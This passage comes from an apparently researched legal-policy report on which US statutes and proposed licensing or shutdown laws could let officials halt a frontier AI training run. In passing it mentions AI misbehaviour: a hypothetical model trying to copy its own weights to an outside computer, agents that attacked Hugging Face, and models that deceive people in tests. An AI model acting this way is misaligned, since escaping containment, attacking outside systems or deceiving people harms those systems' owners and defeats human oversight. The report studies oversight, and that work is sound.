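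These tests give no simple answer for AI. Officials had just used export controls against Anthropic when they approached OpenAI about GPT-5.6, which makes a threat easier to infer. In the cryptography case, the NSA had less direct power over the companies, and Altman's remarks suggest that at least one of them thought the government had a good reason to step in, which would point to persuasion rather than coercion. But publishing a mathematical result is much more clearly speech than launching a commercial product, so pressure to suppress the result would raise a more serious constitutional problem.

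A judge can consider such arguments only if somebody sues, and a company that complies has little reason to. It wants good relations with officials who may review its next model, and a lawsuit would take far longer than a thirteen-day delay. The company also has no order to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act generally lets courts review only final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences, and a request usually has no such consequences.

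In *Bantam Books*, the publishers sued over harm from a distributor's compliance, and in *Vullo*, the NRA sued over harm from insurers' compliance. For AI, the plaintiff might likewise be someone harmed by a company's compliance, such as a customer who lost access to a model or a cryptographer whose project the company cancelled.

Such a plaintiff would have to show that the government caused the harm. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people who said that federal officials had pressed social media companies to suppress their posts lost because they could not tie their injuries to that pressure. The companies had also moderated similar posts on their own judgment. An outside researcher would face the same problem, because Anthropic and OpenAI have said publicly that restricting access to the cryptographic findings was their own decision.

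Even a plaintiff who wins on the law may not be compensated. The Supreme Court revived the NRA's case, but in 2025, seven years after the NRA sued, a federal appeals court held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

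## Which laws already on the books could stop a training run?

Export law does not reach a training run in Texas with an all-American staff, and a request works only if the developer agrees. To stop such a run against the developer's will, officials would need another statute, and Congress has never passed one for stopping AI. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the legal research institute LawAI, reviews eleven older powers that might serve. It concludes that officials could not use them to build a complete licensing system for frontier models. Some of these laws come closer to allowing the more modest step of interrupting a single run.

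| Law | What it allows | Finding needed | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Putting government orders first; allocating materials, services and facilities | The step is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense | The president, or the Commerce Department for computing |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Blocking or prohibiting dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest | A national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | The president, usually through the Treasury or Commerce |
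| Communications Act, section 606 (1934) | Closing radio stations and wire communication facilities | For radio, war or a national emergency; for wire, war or the threat of war | The president |
| Invention Secrecy Act (1951) | Keeping an invention in a patent application secret | Disclosure might harm national security | The patent office, at a defense agency's request |
| Atomic Energy Act (1954) | Stopping the disclosure of nuclear weapons data | Someone has broken the Act or is about to | The attorney general, through a court |
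| Federal Trade Commission Act (1914) | Forbidding unfair or deceptive business practices | For unfairness, likely and substantial injury to consumers | The Federal Trade Commission |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act at the start of the Korean War so that the military could get what it needed from private industry. Its strongest powers are in Title I. The priority power lets the president make a company accept a government contract and perform it ahead of all its other work. The allocation power is broader. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities in such manner, upon such conditions" and to such extent as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Those words easily cover chips, rented computing and data centres.

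"National defense" is broad too. In 1950 it meant military and atomic energy programmes. Congress has since added homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). Critical infrastructure includes computer systems, so an order to protect power grids from a model that is very good at hacking would probably fit the definition.

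Presidents have delegated the Title I powers to six departments. BIS, the office behind the June order on Anthropic, administers the regulations that apply to industry. Officials could therefore issue an order under existing rules.

### Taking the computers away

The government could use its priority power to stop a run by filling the machines with other work. Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 chips, and the Pentagon places a thirty-day priority order for all of them to search for flaws in the software that runs power grids. The developer would have to save its progress and wait. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the government would owe about $216 million. It would also need enough work to keep all the chips busy, because if the search needed only 40,000, training could continue more slowly on the other 60,000.

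An allocation order doesn't require the government to buy anything. Under Commerce's regulations, one kind of allocation order, called a directive, can require a company to stop producing something, to stop using particular facilities, or to divert them to another purpose. Under that wording, officials could forbid a developer from using a named data centre for training. No other power in current US law comes as close to an express authority to halt a training run inside the country.

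LawAI describes two less direct versions. Commerce could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or it could order the others to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous models. LawAI considers either step unlikely and says it would be a more aggressive use of Title I than any before it. No administration has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

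The same regulations let officials allocate only when priority orders alone cannot meet the country's defense needs, or when relying on them would badly disrupt civilian supply. Officials must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers and may not make one company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. A directive that singled out one developer because its model was dangerous would have trouble meeting either condition. Commerce could rewrite its regulations, though that would take time.

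Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can control the "general distribution" of a material in the civilian market only after making certain findings. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without a market dislocation that causes appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, which is broader than the statute's text. An order to one developer arguably does not control general distribution, so the president could issue it without the findings. If a court disagreed, he would have to show that computing power is scarce, not just that a model is dangerous.

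### Is the Act only for production?

Mehra's objection is about the purpose of the Act. Its declared policy is to secure productive capacity and supply, and presidents have mostly used it to get physical goods in a crisis, including ventilators, masks and vaccine ingredients in 2020 and 2021. A halt would use a law designed to increase production to stop a company from producing anything. LawAI finds the general argument that the Act is about production and not restriction legally dubious, but it was responding to critics of a reporting requirement, which restricted very little. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, also reads the Act broadly, as a wartime law that seems intended to allow fairly heavy-handed economic control.

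Officials used the Act early on to restrict activity. In October 1950 they banned the construction of bowling alleys, theatres and other places of amusement to save building materials for defense. There was a wartime precedent: in 1942 the government had closed the country's gold mines to free miners and equipment for more useful metals. In both cases officials stopped one use of a scarce resource to free it for another, whereas officials who halted a training run for safety might be content to leave the chips idle.

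The order would look weaker the more openly officials gave safety as their reason. It would be stronger if the government really needed the chips, for instance to repair software that the new model could break into, but it would have little basis once the repairs were done. A judge might also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance.

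Enforcement would also be fairly awkward. A wilful violation of Title I carries a fine of at most $10,000 or a year in prison, and the fine is too small to deter a frontier developer. The government would probably have to ask a judge for an injunction. It could not simply take over the building, because Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

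### The threat to Anthropic in February 2026

The best-known threat to use the Act against a frontier developer was meant to secure military use of a model rather than to halt development. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly gave the company a few days to agree, or the department would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei replied publicly that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that its model was essential to it.

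The Pentagon chose the supply-chain label, so no court had to decide whether the Act can force a company to change a model's safeguards. Even this disputed use would have compelled the company to supply something, which is much closer to the Act's traditional purpose than a halt. In June, Trump used the Act to rebuild weapons stocks depleted by the war with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). That same month, officials turned to export controls instead to restrict Anthropic's models.

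### Information and voluntary pauses

Two other parts of the Act could help with a halt without imposing one. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies and inspect their records and premises. President Biden used it in his October 2023 executive order on AI to make developers of the most powerful models report their training runs, who held the model weights and how the models did in safety tests. Mehra argues that Biden stretched the Act, though she accepts that section 705 gave him a plausible basis for the disclosure rules. LawAI thinks the legal arguments against the order were weak, but notes that earlier surveys under section 705 had covered an industry at a single point in time, while Biden's order called for reports indefinitely.

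President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but he could not repeal section 705, and a later president could use it again. Officials can't stop a training run they don't know about, and they could use section 705 to find out where the chips are, how far training has gone and what early tests have found.

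Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. LawAI suggests that developers could use it to agree on a pause, or on how quickly to increase the size of their training runs. This would address much of the legal difficulty that Amodei raised in September. Such an agreement would require no new law, but the president would have to approve it and no company would have to sign it.

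### Is the Act in force?

The Defense Production Act was in force in early December 2026, but most of its provisions are temporary and were due to expire within days. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and says the Act lapsed as recently as October and November 2025. A spending law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48.

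Federal funding was due to run out on the same day. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that Congress was likely to pass another temporary spending law, lasting until February or March. That law would have to extend the Defense Production Act expressly, as the September law did.

If the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. The provision on voluntary agreements would stay in effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists it as one of four provisions that do not expire. An approved agreement to slow down AI development could therefore continue after the government's power to order a slowdown had lapsed.

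A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. That limit would probably not prevent a halt, because a president willing to shut down a training run would readily declare an emergency. A June draft amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026) would limit control of civilian distribution to a year, with a possible extension of 180 days, but most training runs are shorter than that.

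### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Most American economic sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Once the president has declared a national emergency, he may block, regulate or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". An order can take effect the same day, and a wilful violation can bring up to twenty years in prison. If IEEPA applied to a frontier developer, the president could use it to stop a training run quickly, and the threat of prison would strongly deter the developer from defying the order.

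Both the threat and the property must have a foreign connection. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the president may use his powers only to deal with the threat he has declared. If a California company lost control of its own model, the threat would be domestic. Officials could instead cite the foreign threat of Chinese spies stealing the weights. But better security might deal with that risk, so they would have to explain why training itself had to stop.

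IEEPA's foreign-property requirement is easier to satisfy in theory. State investment funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have put money into American frontier developers, and the Treasury defines a foreign interest very broadly. But a shareholder does not normally own the company's chips or model weights. If a small foreign shareholding were enough, the president could use IEEPA to run almost any large American company, so a judge would probably look for a narrower reading.

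IEEPA fits much better when a foreign company rents American computers to train its model. A January 2021 executive order allows Commerce to restrict foreign customers' cloud accounts in response to malicious cyber activity. Three years later, Commerce proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who train large models. With a suitable emergency declaration, officials could probably cut off such a customer in the middle of a run.

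The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA in *Learning Resources v. Trump* in February 2026. Trump had used the statute to impose tariffs on most of the world, arguing that the power to "regulate" imports included the power to tax them, and the Court ruled against him six to three. The decision does not directly prevent a halt. IEEPA lists the powers to block and prohibit but does not mention tariffs, so on that narrow point a halt order would have a better textual basis than the tariffs had.

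The Court's reasoning is less helpful to the government. The majority refused to find an enormous power in general wording that no president had used that way in nearly fifty years. Three of its six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine. No president has used IEEPA to stop an American company from making something in the United States either. Government lawyers would have to explain why Congress gave the president that power in a law about foreign threats.

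IEEPA also bars the president from regulating the import or export of information. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok. The exception could protect a developer that publishes its weights or sends text to foreign customers. It would matter less for a training run, which can happen without information crossing a border.

### The wartime communications power

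Section 606 of the Communications Act lets the president close radio stations during a proclaimed war, public peril or other national emergency. During a war or threat of war, he may also close "any facility or station for wire communication" and remove its equipment. Neither power requires a court order or an agency proceeding.

The power over radio is almost useless for stopping a training run. It also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, as every computer chip does, but only those suitable as navigational aids beyond five miles.

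The power over wires is more promising. Congress defined wire communication to include the facilities and services incidental to sending signals by cable, and a frontier data centre depends on cables, so the government could argue that the whole building is such a facility. The better view is that training is computation and that the cables inside the building merely serve it. An order closing only the outside connections would cut off customers and remote staff and could interrupt a run spread over several sites, but a run inside one building might continue.

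Many data centres also carry traffic for hospitals, banks and government offices, so closing a whole facility could do serious damage. And the president would have to proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States. A dangerous American model would not meet that condition unless a hostile state had stolen it or was about to use it.

### Secrecy laws

The Invention Secrecy Act lets a defense agency have a patent application kept secret if disclosure might harm national security. The patent office then issues a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention for renewable periods of a year. In 1978, at the NSA's urging, the office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. It withdrew the order within weeks after an outcry.

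A secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act can block publication of a training method, but it does not stop the company from training with it. The order also depends on a patent application, which a developer that treats its methods as trade secrets never has to file. The Act would have done little for the NSA in the dispute over cryptography research, since companies can find a weakness in a cipher without trying to patent it.

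The Atomic Energy Act treats information about designing nuclear weapons or producing the material for them as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it, whether or not a patent is involved. The government has long maintained that this applies even to information that a private person works out alone. The attorney general can ask a judge for an injunction against anyone about to violate the Act. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere.

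If a model could produce restricted data, officials might use the Act to stop its release or to keep its weights from people without clearance. They could use it to stop a training run only if the run used such data or seemed likely to generate it. Even then, the Act would apply to the nuclear information, so developers could try to filter that out and go on training the model's other abilities. The Act also requires licences for nuclear reactors and some nuclear materials, but not for computers.

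### The Federal Trade Commission

Unlike the other agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has a record of making companies destroy AI models. The FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, misled customers about when it would apply face recognition to their pictures and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with them.

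The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and its staff followed or accused customers whom the system had wrongly matched. The FTC called this an unfair practice. In December 2023 the company agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and to delete the images it had collected and any models it had built from them.

Both companies settled, however, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could order deletion without a company's consent. Each model was also closely connected to the violation, since Everalbum had trained its system on photos it should not have used and Rite Aid's had directly harmed shoppers. If a frontier developer secretly trained on private conversations after promising not to, the same reasoning might allow the FTC to demand deletion of the resulting model, even an unfinished one.

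The FTC would find it much harder to call a run unfair simply because the finished model might be dangerous. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. A model that has never left the laboratory has no customers, so the FTC would have to argue that it was likely to escape or that the company's own staff were likely to misuse it. A small chance of an enormous disaster might not count as likely.

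Deception may be a more practical ground. If a developer publicly promised to stop training when a model passed a certain danger threshold, then secretly continued, the FTC could argue that it had misled customers. The FTC can ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or about to. The judge might only order the company to correct its statement, but could conceivably order it to keep the promise. A developer that had never promised to stop would not face this risk.

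FTC cases also tend to come late. Rite Aid had stopped using face recognition in 2020, three years before the settlement. Settlements aren't necessarily permanent, either. In December 2025, the FTC cited the Trump administration's AI policy in cancelling a 2024 order that had barred Rytr, a small company, from selling a tool for writing customer reviews.

The FTC can also demand documents and testimony from a developer before it brings any case. Such a demand does not stop training, but the investigation may end in a settlement. In a settlement, the company can agree to conditions that a judge might not have had the power to impose after a trial, and these could include limits on training.

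## How would a licensing system with power to suspend work?

Under the older statutes, a developer is free to train a model until officials find a lawful reason to stop it. Under a licensing law, Congress would forbid training without permission, and the developer would have to show that the work was safe before starting. The government might have to prove that computing power is scarce to halt a training run under the Defense Production Act, whereas a licensing agency could refuse permission because the developer had not yet shown that the run was safe.

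Under a licensing system, a developer refused a licence would have to sue to begin training. A judge who found the refusal unlawful would usually send the application back to the agency instead of granting the licence. The developer could not train the model during the lawsuit or while the agency reconsidered.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing system would require a new statute, because the major questions doctrine and other limits on agency power prevent any agency from creating one on its own. They expect courts to uphold a well-drafted statute, although developers would probably challenge it on free-speech grounds.

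### What would need a licence?

Release is the easiest stage to license, because the agency has a finished model to test. But a licence for release alone would not cover training or internal use.

A licence for training would cover the earliest stage, but officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, based on the planned size of the training run, the behaviour of earlier models, the company's security and its plans for testing during training. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests standards that would suit such a licence, including a risk assessment before training and a rule against large jumps in capability from one model to the next.

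Congress could also license large computing clusters, which are few and hard to hide. Suspending a whole cluster would stop its other customers' ordinary work, so the agency would need the power to stop large training jobs and leave the rest running.

A regulator can require more than one of these licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has traditionally issued one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, and Mark and Scher suggest this as one template for AI. An agency could decide first whether a developer may train a model, then whether its staff may use it, and finally whether customers may.

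The law also needs a threshold, so that it doesn't cover every university laboratory. Most proposals base it on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets it at 10^26 operations, while Anthropic proposes 10^25 for companies above a certain size. Any fixed number will become outdated as developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing. Developers might also stay under it by doing more of the work after the main training run. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, deals with this by counting the computing used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes.

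A licensing system needs a way to update its definition of which AI systems it covers. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. This requirement would prevent the department from expanding its own authority, but it could easily leave the definition out of date for years.

### How other regulators stop licensed work

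The agency needs to be able to suspend a company's licence quickly. American regulators already do this in drug testing, nuclear power and driverless cars.

| | Drug trials | Nuclear reactors | Driverless cars in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Testing a new drug on people | Building a reactor, then running it | Testing with nobody at the wheel, then offering public service |
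| Grounds for an immediate stop | An unreasonable and significant risk, or too little information to judge the risk | Public health, safety or interest, or a wilful violation | An unreasonable risk to public safety |
| Hearing before the stop? | No | No | No |
| Way back | The agency accepts the company's written response | The company meets the agency's conditions or wins a hearing | The company satisfies the agency that it has fixed the problem, or wins a hearing |

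A drug company may start a trial 30 days after sending its plan and safety data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the FDA objects. Officials can stop a trial by imposing a clinical hold, which they can do by telephone. They must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, and once the company has answered all their concerns, they have 30 days to reply. The FDA can impose a hold because information is missing, without proving that the drug is dangerous. With a similar power, an AI agency could stop a training run because the developer had not tested the model's hacking ability.

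In July 2025, after three patients who had received Sarepta's gene therapies died, the FDA put several of the company's trials on hold. For Elevidys, an approved treatment already on sale, the agency began by asking Sarepta to stop shipments. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. This is an argument for licensing AI training as well as release, since an agency may find it easier to refuse permission for the next step than to withdraw a product that people already use.

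NRC orders can take effect before a hearing too. The company must obey while it contests the order, but it can ask for early relief by arguing that officials acted on mere suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to stop producing power because control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although no equipment had failed. The owner replaced managers and retrained staff, and the plant did not restart for about two years. A frontier developer could likewise lose its licence because its staff ignored alarms or left the model weights poorly guarded, even if the model had passed every test.

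The California case began on 2 October 2023, when a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It found that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not at first shown it the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

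The order took effect in a day, but the department needed three weeks to reach its decision, partly because it depended on Cruise for the evidence. A frontier training run might be half finished in that time. The suspension was only partial, since Cruise could still test cars in California with a human driver aboard. An AI agency could similarly stop a model's release but let researchers keep studying it in a secure laboratory. The department set no end date for the suspension, and Cruise had not regained its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

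### Notice and a second chance

Section 558(c) of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets a default rule for suspending or withdrawing federal licences. Before an agency starts proceedings, it must tell the licence holder in writing what facts may justify the action, and give the holder a chance to show that it is complying with the law or to start complying. The definition of a licence includes almost any form of official permission, so the rule would apply to a permit for AI training unless Congress provided otherwise.

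The agency can skip both steps if the violation was wilful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. If a licensed developer forgets to file a test report, the agency must warn it, and the developer can continue training if it files the report the next day. If the developer had hidden the report because the results were bad, the agency could move to suspend the licence without a warning. It could do the same if the model had tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer, even if the developer was not at fault.

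The exceptions are broad, but a court can examine whether the agency had good grounds for using one. The Constitution also requires a fair procedure. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York's racing authorities had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that they could suspend him before a full hearing, but ruled against the state because the law did not assure him of a prompt hearing afterwards. A law that let officials suspend a training run for months without a hearing would have the same defect.

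Section 558(c) also keeps a licence for a continuing activity in force past its expiry date until the agency decides on renewal, provided the holder applied in time. An agency that issued six-month training licences could not end a run by leaving the renewal application unanswered. The agency would probably be in a stronger position if it required a separate permission for each stage of training, because a company would not yet hold the permission for the next stage and the agency would have nothing to suspend. The section mainly entitles a company in that position to a decision within a reasonable time.

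### Could officials stop training under the AI proposals?

Anderljung and colleagues made an early and influential case for licensing frontier AI. The 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly. They suggested licensing as one of several ways to enforce safety standards, and it would cover deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models. Under this proposal, an official could therefore stop training only if lawmakers extended licensing to development. Congress has not enacted licensing for either deployment or development.

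The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that refused could not deploy its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. These duties would begin once the company took steps to start a training run, but officials would have no power to stop the run. They also could not block the release of a model that tested badly, because the ban on deployment applies only to developers that fail to cooperate. The ban would not cover internal use either, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody.

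The bill would require the Secretary to send Congress a plan within 360 days for stronger, permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, a research group concerned with catastrophic AI risk, called the bill "an exciting step" that would help the government understand what developers are doing. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since it was referred to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Hawley was still promoting it in September as a way to put "a little more process" around the administration's informal testing, Roll Call reported.

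On 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Amodei called for a government power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

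Under a legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, an agency could act if the developer had not completed the required reports and evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified, lacked independence or had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

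None of these remedies would stop a training run. The gap is odd because two of the four risks, loss of control and automated research, can arise inside the company before a model is released. The framework asks developers to assess the risks of internal use, so a statute based on it might define deployment broadly enough to include use by staff. Amodei accepts that more aggressive measures may be necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if AI comes to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft.

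Anthropic's plan is also weaker than a licence in one respect, because one of its several optional safeguards would require the agency to sue to obtain a remedy, which would put the burden back on the government. The agency could act first in an imminent emergency, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, evaluators could not block a release at all.

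Also in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would license auditors rather than developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors to check them. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the auditors would report every six months and that the Commerce Department could order extra audits after a serious incident.

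No official could suspend a training run under the draft. A judge might conceivably forbid a developer to continue until it had hired an auditor, but would more likely just order it to hire one. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating AI model development, so it might prevent a state from creating its own training licence.

The sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would also make large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), another summary from Trahan's office. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Democratic co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). In early September the bill was still awaiting committee action, according to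 LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Eleven other AI-related bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, is the only one of these bills that would clearly stop training. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its final approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*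 (2026).

Congress would impose the initial halt, so officials would not have to find that a particular training run was dangerous. They would only decide when to lift the halt. The halt could last a long time, because major federal rules often take more than a year to write. A new agency could also take longer to open than the Department of Homeland Security, which opened about three months after Congress created it in 2002 but was built mostly from existing agencies.

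Under the bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office defended the pause by pointing out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their safeguards fell behind.

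A court would probably want much more precise definitions than the bill provides before it sent anyone to prison. The ban would cover a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and a developer could reasonably ask whether models already on sale meet that description. The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people, which some existing models have shown in tests. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously, called for a more measured approach.

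### Objections to licensing

Large companies can often bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones, and they may help write rules that keep competitors out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's framework exempts developers that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The exemption protects small start-ups, but a challenger that grows past either limit would have to follow rules that its older rivals had helped shape.

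Developers could also capture the evaluators by hiring the most lenient ones. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones, who would be paid from a common fund. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts a role for private evaluators but insists that the government always be able to act when they fail.

A licensing agency could also favour companies that please the president and delay the others. The June order made this fear more concrete, because it applied to a company already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic proposes limiting the agency to listed violations, requiring equal treatment of models with equal abilities, and giving developers a fast appeal. These rules would not remove the danger, but a developer could cite a rival's easier treatment in court. Trahan makes a related argument for putting AI safety in the Commerce Department,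 "out in the open" instead of inside the national security agencies.

Delay is harder to avoid. Mark and Scher think that the procedures agencies must follow may be too slow for AI. If a review and a training run each took 90 days, licensing would double the time needed to train a model. Congress could copy the FDA's rule that work may begin after 30 days unless officials object. But an understaffed agency would then let some runs start without proper review, undoing much of the benefit of putting the burden on the developer.

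Regulators may also know too little to make good decisions. Amodei made this argument against detailed AI laws in 2023 and 2024, when it was unclear what form the risks would take, and supported disclosure rules instead. By June 2026 he thought the cyber abilities of Anthropic's models had made the risks clear enough for binding rules.

If companies needed a licence to train models, they might train abroad. A licence to release models in the United States could apply wherever the models were trained, so moving would not avoid it. A company that moved would also still need enormous data centres and American chips, whose export the Commerce Department can restrict. These obstacles would slow a move, but they would do nothing about Chinese developers, who are already outside the system.

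Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on reaching one. Casar defended this approach by arguing that no other industry sets its own safety limits according to how much risk it is willing to accept.

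## What would laws requiring a shutdown capability add?

A licensing agency would decide in advance whether a developer may train or release a model. Some lawmakers have proposed narrower laws that would let companies build what they like as long as they can shut it down. California's legislature passed such a bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A bill now in Congress would also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to carry out a shutdown.

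A duty to have an off-switch is separate from a power to order its use, though people call both a "kill switch". If only the duty were in force, a developer with a fully working off-switch could lawfully never use it.

Perez examined the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft and found that none requires the company to build a way to interrupt a running model. Perez's incident data offer only weak support for requiring one by law. The technology to stop the AI agent was missing in 30 incidents, but 23 of those involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents.

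### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), passed the California Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9 in late August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning (training an existing model further on additional data), but only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

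The bill would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it started training a covered model. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, and stopping the model and all its derivatives wherever the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with lighter fine-tuning and copies combined with other software.

The bill gave a matching duty to companies that operate large computing clusters, which it defined as machines with fast connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of exactly that size would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to check who the customer was and whether it intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any machines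 the customer was using to train or run models, so it could have stopped a run if the developer had lost control of its own systems. The fine for ignoring the duty was small, at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one.

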